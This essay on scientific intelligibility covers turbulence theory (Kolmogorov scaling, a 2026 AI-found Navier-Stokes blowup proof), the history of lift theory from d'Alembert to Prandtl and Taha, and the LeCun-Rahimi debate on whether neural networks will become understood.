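In 2021 Konrad Goc, Parviz Moin and colleagues used this method to simulate a complete model aircraft with its flaps and slats out for landing. Each run took less than a day, and the maximum lift coefficient was within 0.05 of the wind-tunnel value. This coefficient is a standard measure of lift and is typically between 2 and 3 in this condition. By 2025 engineers could buy software that ran such simulations on graphics processors. Whole-aircraft simulations in 2025 and 2026 still used models for the small eddies, and direct simulation of an airliner in flight was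 not possible.

### What physicists understand

Most of what people can explain about turbulence concerns how energy moves between eddies of different sizes. In 1922, Lewis Fry Richardson described how large eddies produce smaller ones, which produce still smaller ones, until viscosity turns the motion of the smallest into heat. Physicists call this the energy cascade.

Vortex stretching contributes to the cascade. When the surrounding flow stretches a thin tube of spinning fluid to twice its length, the tube's cross-section halves because its volume stays the same. Its rate of spin then doubles because angular momentum is conserved, just as a skater spins faster when she pulls in her arms. This moves energy into a narrower, faster whirl. Maurizio Carbone and Andrew Bragg calculated in 2020 that another process contributes even more. In this process, where the flow is already deforming the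 fluid, it comes to deform it more strongly.

This account also applies to altered versions of the system, as an adequate explanation should. In a flow confined to a plane, every axis of spin points out of the plane, so the flow cannot stretch the vortices. Robert Kraichnan predicted in 1967 that energy in such a flow would move towards larger eddies, and experimenters have since observed this in thin layers of fluid.

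In 1941 Andrei Kolmogorov worked out how the cascade distributes energy. He assumed that eddies much smaller than the whole flow, but still too big for viscosity to matter, have lost all trace of how the flow began. Their energy can then depend only on D and on their size, which physicists express as a wavenumber k that grows as the eddies shrink. The units do the rest. D is in square metres per second cubed, k is in inverse metres, and the energy spectrum E(k), the energy per kilogram at each wavenumber, is in cubic metres per second squared. Only one combination of D and k has the right units:

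E(k) = C × D^(2/3) × k^(−5/3)

The constant C is about 1.5. In 1962 Harold Grant, Robert Stewart and Anthony Moilliet published measurements from a fast tidal channel in British Columbia that matched the predicted slope over a wide range of eddy sizes. The same law fits flows in wind tunnels, the atmosphere and the sea, so a three-line argument applies to many flows that nobody could describe in detail.

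Kolmogorov also obtained a result without any adjustable constant. Take two points a distance r apart, and let δu be the difference between their velocities along the line that joins them. His four-fifths law is:

⟨(δu)³⟩ = −(4/5) × D × r

He derived it from the Navier-Stokes equations for turbulence that is statistically the same everywhere and in all directions, in the limit of very high Reynolds number. This is a rare case in which the closure problem does not block the derivation. The equation for the average square of δu contains the average cube as an unknown, but for eddies of intermediate size every other term either vanishes or reduces to D, so the equation can be solved for the cube directly. The minus sign reflects the flow of energy from large eddies to small ones.

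Real turbulence departs from Kolmogorov's picture in the higher powers of the velocity difference δu. If eddies of every size were scaled copies of one another, the average of |δu|^p would grow as r^(p/3), so the sixth power would grow as r². Measurements give about r^1.78, because intense motion is concentrated in small, scattered regions that affect high powers much more than low ones. The measured spectral slope is also slightly different from −5/3, closer to −1.7, and the four-fifths law becomes accurate only slowly as the Reynolds number rises.

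In 1994 Zhen-Su She and Emmanuel Leveque found a short formula for the exponents, p/9 + 2 − 2 × (2/3)^(p/3), which gives 1.78 for the sixth power and agrees well with experiments. But they based it on assumptions about the most intense regions, and nobody has derived it from the Navier-Stokes equations. Nobody has derived the rule that D is roughly U³/L either. That rule implies that the rate of heating hardly depends on viscosity, even though viscosity causes the heating.

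Turbulence near walls has more visible structure, and fluid dynamicists have long studied its streaks of slow and fast fluid, its vortices, and the bursts that throw slow fluid outward or sweep fast fluid in. To find out which of these matter most, Andrés Cremades, Sergio Hoyas, Ricardo Vinuesa and colleagues borrowed a method for explaining neural networks. They trained a network to predict the fluid's velocity a moment later in a simulated channel, then used Shapley values to estimate how much each part of the current flow contributed to the prediction. Shapley values were designed to divide a team's winnings according to how much each player adds, on average, to every possible group of teammates.

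In 2024 they reported that the most important structures were not always the ones that contributed most to the Reynolds stress. In 2025 Cremades, Hoyas and Vinuesa used the scores to identify the important regions, and found that these overlapped only partly with the traditional structures. The scores rank regions by their importance to the network's prediction, which matches their importance to the flow only if the network relies on the same causes. The scores also don't explain why a region matters. Still, the result suggests that researchers may have been describing wall turbulence in terms of the wrong parts, much as neuroscientists would if they described a chip by its "Donkey Kong transistors".

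### The singularity proof of September 2026

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by the equations can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that it can. About 10,000 AI agents working together had found the proof in roughly 88 hours.

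OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* gives the proof. For every positive viscosity, it constructs a flow that starts at rest in unbounded space and is driven by a smooth external force acting on a limited region for a limited time. The fluid's energy stays bounded, but its maximum speed goes to infinity in finite time. This proves statement C of the official problem, which allows an external force.

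Any flow satisfies the equations if f is defined as whatever force would balance them. The difficulty is to find a flow that becomes infinitely fast while the force it requires stays smooth. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inward, shoots out along its axis and becomes thinner and thinner. If τ is the time left before the singularity, the core's radius shrinks as τ^(1/2), its length as τ^(1/2−h) and its speed grows as τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a small positive number below 0.01. The energy is proportional to the volume times the square of the speed:

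τ^(3/2−h) × τ^(−1−2h) = τ^(1/2−3h)

For example, when h is 0.005 and the remaining time falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, the core becomes ten times thinner and slightly more than ten times faster, but keeps only about a ninth of its energy.

The vortex alone would not work, because the ring of fluid around its core would need an unlimited outside force to keep the equations in balance. OpenAI's construction fills the ring with rapidly oscillating pulses. Their velocities average to zero around the ring, but the products of those velocities do not, so the pulses carry momentum to where it is missing. The proof therefore depends on Reynolds stresses, which also make turbulence hard to model. A tiny outside force starts each pulse, the shear of the vortex makes it grow, and viscosity then damps it out.

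Another AI system took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out, people still have to check that the Lean statement is the one they wanted to prove.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had laid the groundwork by 2023, proving that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can develop a singularity under an outside force that isn't smooth. Their method adds up an infinite series of layers, each finer than the last. In a post on their work, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains that the coarse layers amplify the fine ones but are hardly affected by them.

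*Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* (Laín-Sanclemente, 2026) describes how this makes the problem manageable. Each layer's equation involves only that layer and the coarser ones. The equation is no easier to solve than the original unless the layer's effect on itself is small enough to ignore. In that case it becomes linear, and the outside force can absorb the resulting error.

The pair worked with Fan Zheng to extend the method to a version of the Navier-Stokes equations with weakened viscosity. According to *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026), the force in the original Euler construction was only guaranteed to be differentiable once. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster removed this limitation for the Euler equations, with heavy use of AI, and announced their result hours before OpenAI announced its own.

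OpenAI's paper does not cite Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa, but Laín-Sanclemente lists the paper among the works that use layers, and Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on the pair's ideas. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told the magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that a singularity can also form without any outside force. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they first built an approximate solution numerically, then showed that an exact one lies close to it. They too had a computer check the proof in Lean.

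None of this affects aircraft design. Air consists of molecules, so no part of it can shrink indefinitely, and the assumption of constant density fails well before the air reaches the speed of sound. The layer method also depends on choosing a flow in which inconvenient terms are small, but engineers have to deal with whatever flow their wing produces. Their simulations cannot resolve eddies smaller than the grid, and they already know from experiments where their models are reliable. Tao (2026) similarly wrote on 3 September, before OpenAI's announcement, that a proof either way "would not radically transform" the modelling of weather or climate.

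### Settling a question without understanding turbulence

The proof settles whether the equations can break down, but it does not help explain the drag on a wing, the 1.78 exponent or the behaviour of the streaks near a wall. Kolmogorov explained the energy spectrum 85 years earlier, without knowing the answer.

Mathematicians make a similar distinction about their own subject. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) discussed Alpöge and Buckmaster's first results in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. He wrote that solving such problems is "only a proxy goal" and that the main goal is mathematical understanding and insight. Without that understanding, he thinks, even the Navier-Stokes problem matters much less to mathematics than the popular press suggests. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that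 usefulness also depends on understanding, because people who lack it can't work out what to ask.

A proof that few people understand can still become clearer. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read, and the two spent weeks rewriting it. Lei and Ren's *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) reworked OpenAI's argument within three months. It builds the background flow from a finite number of pieces instead of an infinite series of corrections, and it eliminates three stages of the construction. The opacity of OpenAI's proof was therefore partly practical, since work made the argument easier to follow. But understanding every line of the new version means understanding one carefully designed vortex, which doesn't explain the turbulence behind a lorry.

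### Different verdicts for different questions

Whether turbulence is intelligible depends on what someone wants to know about it:

| Question about a turbulent flow | Status for human investigators |
|---|---|
| When does turbulence in a pipe last? | Intelligible |
| How is energy spread over eddies of different sizes? | Intelligible, apart from small corrections |
| Why does the sixth power grow as r^1.78? | Probably practically opaque |
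| At exactly what angle will a new aircraft stall? | Tractable with a large budget, but perhaps without a graspable explanation |
| Where will each small eddy be after many turns of the largest ones? | Apparently intrinsically unintelligible |

The exponents probably have an explanation that people could grasp. She and Leveque's formula is short and accurate, which would be surprising if the numbers had no simple cause. Also, in 1995 several groups, including Krzysztof Gawędzki and Antti Kupiainen, calculated exponents of this kind for a simpler problem, a dye carried along by a randomly changing flow. They started from the governing equation and did not have to guess a formula.

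Stall is a less clear case. Engineers can explain in general why air separates from a wing, but they need a wind tunnel or a large simulation to find the exact angle at which this happens on a new design. A simulation gives them that angle, but not a rule they could apply in their heads to the next aircraft. There may be no such rule that is accurate to within a degree, so it is only a conjecture that stall is practically opaque at that accuracy rather than intrinsically unintelligible.

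The case for intrinsic unintelligibility is strongest for the paths of individual eddies. In 1969 Edward Lorenz argued that errors in the smallest eddies quickly spread to larger ones, and that better measurements would bring less and less benefit. In Kolmogorov's theory, the time an eddy takes to turn over is proportional to its size to the power 2/3. An eddy half as big therefore turns over in 0.63 of the time. Suppose an error takes one turnover time to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as big. Measuring the flow twice as finely then adds 0.63 of what the previous improvement added, and the total gain from endless improvements is limited:

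1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + … = 2.7

By Lorenz's limit, the forecast fails after 2.7 turnovers of the largest eddies, however fine the measurements. For three stars in orbit, every thousandfold gain in precision adds ten years to the forecast. Viscosity makes Lorenz's limit less strict because there are no eddies smaller than η, so below that size more precision extends the forecast again. But each tenfold improvement adds only a few turnovers of the smallest eddies, which at a high Reynolds number is a tiny fraction of a turnover of the largest.

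Even a perfect forecast would not be an explanation a person could grasp, because it would have to start from the velocity at billions of points. A short description of the starting state would leave out the details that determine where the eddies go. This is strong evidence but not proof, and it covers only typical turbulent flows. Mathematicians have designed idealised fluid flows that can carry out any computation, and they can prove that some questions about those flows have no general method of solution.

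## Flight: how lift became analysable

Nobody can fully solve the equations that govern the air around a wing, but a student can calculate the lift of a simple wing in a few lines. This became possible only in the early twentieth century, about 150 years after Leonhard Euler wrote down the equations for a frictionless fluid. For most of that time, the theory's prediction of the force on a moving body was obviously wrong.

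### D'Alembert's paradox

According to the theory, a body moving steadily through a frictionless fluid meets no resistance. *Genesis of d'Alembert's paradox and analytical elaboration of the drag problem* (Grimberg, Pauls and Frisch, 2008) traces this result through several mathematicians who found it and refused to believe it. Jean-Charles de Borda gave a short argument for it in 1766. If a falling weight pulls a body through still fluid at constant speed, the energy the weight gives up has to go into the fluid. But a frictionless fluid cannot turn energy into heat, and its kinetic energy stays constant because the same pattern of flow travels along with the body. The weight therefore gives up no energy, which is possible only if it weighs nothing. Borda concluded that energy conservation did not apply to the problem.

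Euler had come close to the same result in 1745 but avoided it by counting only the forces on the front of the body. Jean le Rond d'Alembert was the first to accept that the theory implied it. In 1768 he considered a body whose back mirrors its front, so that the pressures on the two halves cancel, and called the result "a singular paradox which I leave to future Geometers to elucidate".

In 1846 Adhémar Barré de Saint-Venant extended the paradox to bodies of any shape and attributed it to the missing friction. He was right, but this didn't help anyone calculate a force, because the equations with friction were too hard to solve. The friction of air is also so weak that it was difficult to see how it could matter. Theorists went on studying frictionless flows while engineers relied on experiments. *Book Review*, an essay on Olivier Darrigol's history of hydrodynamics, quotes his estimate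 that nearly two centuries passed between the first equations and a theory of resistance at high Reynolds numbers.

### Circulation

The frictionless theory predicts lift if the air has *circulation* around the wing. Circulation, Γ, is the total found by following a closed loop around the wing, multiplying the length of each short step by the air's speed in that direction, and adding the products. It is zero if the flow past the top matches the flow past the bottom, and positive if the air on top is faster.

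A thin wing shows how circulation is related to lift. Let the wing have chord c (its length from front to back) and move at speed U through air of density ρ. Suppose the air passes over the top at U + v and underneath at U − v. Bernoulli's law for frictionless flow makes the pressure lower where the air is faster:

pressure difference = ½ρ(U + v)² − ½ρ(U − v)² = 2ρUv

circulation = (U + v)c − (U − v)c = 2vc

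lift per metre of span = 2ρUv × c = ρUΓ

In a real flow v varies along the chord, but the same calculation works for each short piece of the chord. In the first decade of the twentieth century, Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski showed that, for a wing section of any shape, lift equals density times speed times circulation. This result is now called the Kutta-Joukowski theorem.

This leaves the problem of finding Γ. *A Response to "Application of Gauss's Principle to the Classical Airfoil Lift"* (Taha, 2026) writes the possible flows around a wing section as u₀ + Γu₁, where u₀ has no circulation and u₁ only circulates. For every value of Γ, the flow satisfies the frictionless equations, does not pass through the wing and matches the undisturbed wind far away. The equations therefore give, in Taha's words, "everything except the very quantity that early aeronautical engineers needed".

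Kutta's solution depends on the sharp edge at the back of a wing. For almost every value of Γ, the calculated air whips around that edge at infinite speed. Exactly one value lets the air leave the edge smoothly, and the *Kutta condition* is the rule that this is the right one. For a thin flat section at a small angle α to the wind, measured in radians, it gives:

Γ = πcUα

Take a section with a chord of 1.5 metres, flying at 60 metres per second in air with a density of 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre. An angle of 5 degrees is 0.0873 radians, so:

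Γ = π × 1.5 × 60 × 0.0873 = 24.7 m²/s

lift per metre = 1.225 × 60 × 24.7 ≈ 1,800 N

Each metre of wing can therefore hold up about 185 kilograms. The formula also predicts that doubling the wing's angle would double the lift and doubling the speed would quadruple it. Taha reports that measured lift is often within 10% of the theory's value.

### Prandtl's boundary layer

The formula's success made its omission of friction more puzzling. Lord Kelvin had proved that circulation can't start from nothing in a frictionless fluid, so a wing starting from rest would never acquire any.

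In 1904 the German engineer Ludwig Prandtl proposed that friction matters only very near the surface (Anderson, 2005, *Ludwig Prandtl's Boundary Layer*). Air touching the wing sticks to it, and within a thin *boundary layer* the speed rises from zero to that of the outer flow. Air takes 0.025 seconds to travel from the front of the example wing to the back, and in that time viscosity alone can spread the slowing about 0.6 millimetres from the surface. The actual layer is several times thicker, and turbulence can thicken it to about two centimetres at the trailing edge, which is still small compared with the chord of 1.5 metres.

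Pressure hardly changes across such a thin layer, so engineers can calculate the pressure on the wing as if the air were frictionless. They need to account for viscosity only when calculating the friction along the surface.

The boundary layer also explains how weak friction can cause strong drag. Pressure rises towards the back of a body, which slows the air flowing there. The outer air is fast enough to keep going, but the slower air near the surface may stop and turn back, forcing the whole flow away from the body. Behind a blunt object such as a lorry, this separation leaves a broad, low-pressure wake. The pressures on the front and back then no longer cancel, so d'Alembert's argument for zero drag fails.

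The boundary layer on a wing lets circulation begin. *Can lift be generated in a steady inviscid flow?* (Liu, 2023) describes a simulation of a wing section that suddenly starts moving through air at a 6-degree angle of attack. At first the air flows around the trailing edge, as frictionless theory allows, and there is no lift. As the boundary layer develops, the point where the air leaves the wing moves to the trailing edge, and the lift rises to its steady value. Meanwhile, the wing sheds a vortex that spins in the opposite direction to the circulation around the wing. The two circulations add up to zero, as Kelvin's theorem requires for a loop enclosing both.

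### From a section to a whole wing

The formula for a section ignores the tips of the wing, where air escapes from the high pressure below to the low pressure above. Frederick Lanchester, an English car maker, connected lift with the resulting vortices in the 1890s. In 1918 and 1919, Prandtl published a way to calculate their effect, now called *lifting-line theory*. It represents the wing as a line, with circulation that varies along the span. Wherever the circulation changes, a vortex trails behind, and together these vortices push the air around the wing downwards. Each section then behaves as Kutta's theory predicts for a wing at a smaller angle to the air.

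The calculation is simplest for a wing whose chord tapers in the shape of an ellipse. If its aspect ratio A is the span divided by the average chord, the effective angle is:

α / (1 + 2/A)

With a span of 12 metres and an average chord of 1.5 metres, A is 8, and the effective angle of attack falls from 5 degrees to 4. Average lift falls from about 1,800 to 1,450 newtons per metre, or 17,400 newtons for the wing. The force also tilts backwards by one degree, which adds about 25 newtons of drag per metre. This *induced drag* exists even without friction, because the wing continually leaves energy in its vortices. Borda's argument fails here too, because the fluid's energy is no longer constant.

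Lifting-line theory let designers work out how a wing's length, shape and twist would affect its lift and drag before they built it. Taha quotes the engineer Theodore von Kármán, who called the theory "the very basis of the scientific design of all our airplanes", at least for moderate speeds.

Section theory fails at large angles. At 20 degrees, it predicts about 7,250 newtons of lift per metre for the example section. But typically at around 15 degrees, the boundary layer on top can no longer move against the rising pressure. The wing then stalls, and its lift stops growing and usually drops. Γ = πcUα cannot predict the stall because it assumes that the air follows the surface.

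### Cambridge and Göttingen

British and German experts disagreed about circulation for years. *The Enigma of the Aerofoil*, by the sociologist of science David Bloor, covers the dispute from 1909 to 1930. The British experts, led by Lord Rayleigh, were mostly mathematical physicists trained at Cambridge. They pictured air breaking away from both edges of the wing and enclosing a wake of dead air. Rayleigh's 1876 formula for the force on a flat plate gives about 420 newtons per metre for the example section, less than a quarter of the circulation theory's figure.

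The Germans, led by Prandtl at Göttingen, came from technical colleges and tested the circulation theory on model wings in wind tunnels. Eckert (2017) emphasises a seminar run by the Göttingen mathematician Felix Klein, in which academics worked on practical problems.

*Rival Theories of Aerofoil, 1904–26*, the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's summary of Bloor's project, reports that the British knew of the German work but found it unhelpful, and accepted it only in about 1926. They also had a clue of their own in Rayleigh's 1877 analysis of the swerve of a spinning tennis ball, which involves the same kind of circulation.

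Starr, who reviewed Bloor's book in 2011, thinks they had good reason to resist the theory, because it assumed a frictionless fluid, in which circulation could never have begun. They preferred to work from the viscous equations. A reviewer for the magazine Flying adds that they wanted a theory that would hold at any angle, including those at which a wing stalls, while Prandtl concentrated on the small range of angles that aircraft use.

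The British were right that the circulation theory was incomplete and that accounting for stall would require the viscous equations. Modern simulations of stall do start from those equations, using computers that did not exist in 1920. But the Germans were also right that an engineer could use circulation without first explaining how it arose, as long as the lift calculated with the Kutta condition matched measurements.

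In 1925 the Cambridge-trained engineer Richard Southwell told the Royal Aeronautical Society that "we have next to no idea" why a wing lifts. By then Prandtl's formulas had been in print for years. Lift at small angles was opaque to Southwell in practice, but it was not intrinsically unintelligible. He couldn't explain it because he was looking for an explanation that covered everything.

### Wings that fit the theory

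According to Taha, the classical theory of lift requires steady flow, a streamlined body, a small angle of attack and a sharp trailing edge. Most possible objects in most possible winds fail at least one of these conditions, but designers can choose objects that meet all four.

In *Optimization of Airfoils for Maximum Lift*, a design study, Robert Liebeck and Allen Ormsbee start with the boundary layer instead of the shape. They look for the pressures along the surface that give the most lift without separation, then use frictionless theory to find a shape that produces those pressures. The theory can describe the resulting airfoil because the method is limited to pressures that keep the flow attached.

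Designers also plan for pilots who leave the safe range. Many wings have a slight twist that gives the tips a smaller angle than the root. The root therefore stalls first, and the ailerons near the tips can still control the roll. Designers can arrange this without an exact theory of the separated flow.

Designers gave up little by staying within the theory, because the flows that are easy to analyse are also the efficient ones. Air that follows the wing's surface gives high lift and low drag, whereas separated air wastes energy. Builders who lacked the theory often chose worse shapes. According to Starr, designers outside Germany stuck to thin, concave wing sections during the First World War, which were weak and inefficient.

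This agreement between what works and what people can analyse was partly luck, and it isn't complete even in flight. When Concorde landed at a steep angle, vortices of separated air above its wings gave it extra lift. Hovering insects also depend on separated, rapidly changing flow. Engineers can explain these cases in outline, but the formula for the example section does not apply to them.

### Can anyone explain lift?

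Newspapers and magazines regularly claim that nobody knows why planes fly. The *Flying* reviewer opened with "You will never understand lift." Part of the confusion comes from a popular but wrong explanation, which says that air going over the curved top has farther to travel and must speed up to meet the air from below at the trailing edge. Nothing makes the two streams arrive together, and a flat plate generates lift even though both of its sides are the same length. In the worked example, the air averages about 68 metres per second along the top and 52 along the bottom.

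Two better explanations, one based on low pressure above the wing and the other on the air that the wing pushes down, are both correct and give the same force. The elliptical wing needs an average pressure difference of about 970 pascals, or 1% of atmospheric pressure, over its 18 square metres. In lifting-line theory, it also acts as if it deflected all the air passing through a circle as wide as its span. That is about 8,300 kilograms of air per second, which ends up moving down at 2.1 metres per second. Multiplying the pressure difference by the wing area, or the mass of air per second by its downward speed, gives about 17,400 newtons.

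Experts still disagree about why the Kutta condition works. In *Just keep flying*, from Washington University in St. Louis, the engineer David Peters says that "we don't have a physics-based argument for why it works". The usual view is that it stands in for the effect of viscosity at the trailing edge.

Gonzalez and Taha (2022), in *A variational theory of lift*, proposed to derive it without viscosity. They began with a principle of Carl Friedrich Gauss's, by which objects under constraints, such as beads on a wire, depart as little as possible from the motion they would have if they were free. In a frictionless fluid, they argued, pressure only keeps the air from being compressed or entering the wing. Left free, each parcel would move in a straight line at constant speed, so the right circulation is the one that minimises the total squared acceleration:

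S(Γ) = ½ρ ∫ |(u·∇)u|² dA

The integral covers the whole area around the section. For a circular cylinder, the slope of S is proportional to G(G² + 3/2), where G is the circulation in suitable units. The slope is zero only when G is zero, so the cylinder has no lift, as expected. As the trailing edge of a wing section becomes sharper, the circulation at the minimum approaches Kutta's value. For rounded edges, where the Kutta condition gives no answer, the method predicts less lift. UC Irvine's *Pursuit of 'Useless' Knowledge Leads to New Theory of Lift* (2022) said that the theory "fundamentally changes how we understand flight". Taha told *Aerospace America* that some colleagues planned to add ten minutes on it to a class.

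Liu objects that minimising S only removes the infinite speed at the edge, as the Kutta condition already does, and that the method assumes a circulation without being able to account for its origin. He also cites a 1957 experiment in which Paul Craig and John Pellam found almost no lift on bodies in slowly flowing superfluid helium, which has practically no viscosity. Gonzalez and Taha had argued that lift in a superfluid depends on the body's shape.

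Peters and Robert Ormiston disputed the derivation in 2024. They treated the part of the pressure that depends on the circulation Γ as an outside force instead of a constraint force. That part then cancels out of S, leaving S the same for every circulation, so minimising it cannot determine Γ. Taha replies that an outside force, like gravity on a pendulum, would exist without the constraint, whereas this part of the pressure exists only to enforce it.

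Taha's distinction is standard in mechanics, but it doesn't justify the whole derivation. Gauss's principle compares the possible accelerations of a system whose velocities are already known, while Gonzalez and Taha compare flows with different velocities. That step needs a separate justification, so their rule looks more like a promising hypothesis than a consequence of Newton's laws.

The calculation itself is not in doubt. All sides get a circulation of 24.7 for the sharp-edged example, and Gonzalez and Taha agree that the full viscous equations completely determine the flow. The choice of rule matters most for rounded trailing edges. Taha cites simulations in which slight rounding reduces the lift of one kind of section by about 30% at only 2 degrees. A simple rule that reliably predicted such losses would be useful to engineers even if its derivation were still disputed.

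## Machines that worked before they were understood

The Wright brothers flew in 1903, years before most engineers accepted an explanation of lift. People who expect neural networks to become intelligible often cite cases like this. Their argument has four steps:

1. Useful machines have usually worked before anyone had a theory of them.
2. In those cases, the theory came later.
3. Neural networks are useful machines without a theory.
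4. So a theory of neural networks will probably come.

If it does come, and people can grasp it, then neural networks are only practically opaque.

### The alchemy dispute

The best-known statement of this argument came out of a quarrel in December 2017. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, had won a test-of-time award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In his acceptance speech he said that machine learning "has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). Alchemists made many useful discoveries, and according to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), Rahimi meant that researchers increasingly relied on tricks that work well but that they understand very poorly.

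In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He wrote that "engineering artifacts have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory, and the computer before computer science. He thought this happened because theorists like simple phenomena and take up a complex one only once it has practical importance. He likened blaming today's engineers for the missing theory to blaming James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who later worked out its limits.

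LeCun also thought the complaint was dangerous, because similar reasoning had once led researchers to drop neural networks for more than ten years. The networks worked, but nobody could prove that training would settle on a good solution, so researchers turned to methods with better guarantees and worse results.

Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, agreed that alchemical methods were valuable and said that the problem was "one of pedagogy", not of theory. Experts had built up intuitions from a huge number of experiments, but newcomers could not learn them because people in the field talked about entire models instead of small building blocks. He wanted simple experiments and theorems that would let everyone share the insights. In 2018 he and several colleagues made more specific proposals, which, according to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, included deleting the parts of an algorithm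 one at a time to see whether it still works and running "sanity tests" on its results.

The two men disagreed less than their tone suggests. LeCun defended using methods that nobody can yet explain, and Rahimi never asked anyone to stop using them. Rahimi wrote that alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services but that AI had become too important for it. Neither man asked whether a theory explaining these methods has to exist, which must be shown for the argument from history to succeed.

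### Steam engines and the theory of heat

Thomas Newcomen's first successful engine pumped water out of a coal mine in the English Midlands. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The cylinder was 21 inches (53 centimetres) across, so a perfect vacuum would have produced a force of about 22,600 newtons, enough to lift 2.3 tonnes.

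| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1643 | Evangelista Torricelli's barometer shows that the atmosphere exerts pressure |
| 1712 | Newcomen's engine starts work |
| 1769 | Watt patents a separate condenser |
| 1770–72 | John Smeaton runs 130 tests on an experimental engine |
| 1824 | Carnot publishes the limit on what any heat engine can do |
| 1850 | Rudolf Clausius reconciles Carnot's result with the conservation of energy |

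Engineers made most of the improvements to the steam engine before there was a theory of how it worked. Smeaton was disappointed by an engine he had designed for a London waterworks, so he built another at his home near Leeds and varied one factor at a time (Masterton, 2024, *Smeaton vs Watt*). Watt noticed that Newcomen's engine wasted most of its steam reheating a cylinder that cold water had just cooled. He condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot, which cut the engine's coal use by more than half.

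Carnot asked how much work any engine could get from a given amount of heat. He argued that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the heat flows, and not on whether the engine uses steam, air or anything else. Otherwise a better engine could run a perfect one backwards, put all the heat back where it came from, and have work left over for nothing. Carnot thought of heat as a fluid that nobody could create or destroy, which was wrong. Clausius kept the conclusion and replaced the fluid with the principle that heat does not pass from a cold body to a hot one by itself. With temperatures measured from absolute zero, the result is:

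maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

Carnot's formula limits an engine with steam at 100°C (373 K) and a condenser at 40°C (313 K) to turning 16% of its heat into work. Newcomen's engines turned about 1% or less. Engineers could also see from the formula that hotter steam would allow further gains, with steam at 200°C raising the limit to 34%.

LeCun is therefore right that thermodynamics came after the engine, by 112 years if we date it to Carnot and 138 if we date it to Clausius. But Newcomen already knew that atmospheric pressure pushed his piston down. He could have said what each valve was for and what would happen if it stuck, because he had put every part there for a purpose. He didn't have a theory of how efficient such an engine could ever be. The makers of a neural network lack a more basic kind of knowledge, an account of how their own machine does its job.

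### Aeroplanes and the rest of the list

The Wrights did not have the circulation theory of lift, but they had a formula and plenty of data. The formula multiplied a wing's area by the square of its speed, a number that depended on its shape and angle, and a constant that engineers traced back to Smeaton. According to MyLearning, the Wrights used Smeaton's constant and improved on it. The usual value was 0.005, for pressures in pounds per square foot and speeds in miles per hour, and they found that it should be about 0.0033. At 30 miles per hour, the old value gave a pressure of 4.5 pounds per square foot instead of about 3, so anyone who relied on it overestimated a wing's lift by about half.

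The Wright brothers ran wind-tunnel experiments on propellers in early 1903, before designing their own. According to *1903 Wright Propellers*, they concluded that a propeller is a wing that moves in a circle. This partial theory let them apply their knowledge of wings to propellers.

Other items on LeCun's list fit his claim less well. Johannes Kepler explained the telescope in 1611, three years after it appeared. Radio did precede information theory, but James Clerk Maxwell had predicted radio waves in the 1860s, about thirty years before anyone sent a message with them. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer. The first premise is safer in a weaker form, which is that machines often work before people have *all* the theory that later explains them.

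Sometimes a theory is available early but is too incomplete to trust. In 1946 Allen Puckett calculated that a triangular wing at supersonic speed would have much less drag if its thickest line were nearer the front. Walter Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, describes how his group tested this in one of the first large supersonic wind tunnels. The wing with its thickest line forward had more drag than the one with it farther back. Puckett had left out friction, so the group coated both wings with a liquid that dried faster under turbulent air. The air flowed smoothly over about three quarters of the wing with its thickest line farther back, but over only a quarter of the other. The same change in pressure that reduced the drag Puckett had calculated also made the boundary layer turbulent, which increased the drag from friction.

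### Building without a theory

Vincenti later became a historian and spent much of that career studying how engineers manage when theory is missing. Corn (2026) recalls in *Walter G. Vincenti* that he rejected the idea that engineering is just applied science. One of his cases was the Britannia Bridge in Wales, finished in 1850, where trains ran through iron box beams with unsupported spans of 450 feet. Nobody had a theory of such thin-walled structures, so Robert Stephenson's team loaded test pieces and measured what happened.

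Their largest test piece was a one-sixth scale model, and engineers can't infer a bridge's strength directly from its model. Making a beam six times larger in every direction makes it about 36 times as strong but 216 times as heavy, so its strength relative to its weight falls to about one-sixth. Engineers allow for what they don't know with a safety factor, the ratio between the load that would break a structure and the largest load they expect. A factor of four allows for defective iron and some errors in theory. A safety factor helps only if the designer knows how to make the structure safer, which for a beam usually means adding metal in the right place.

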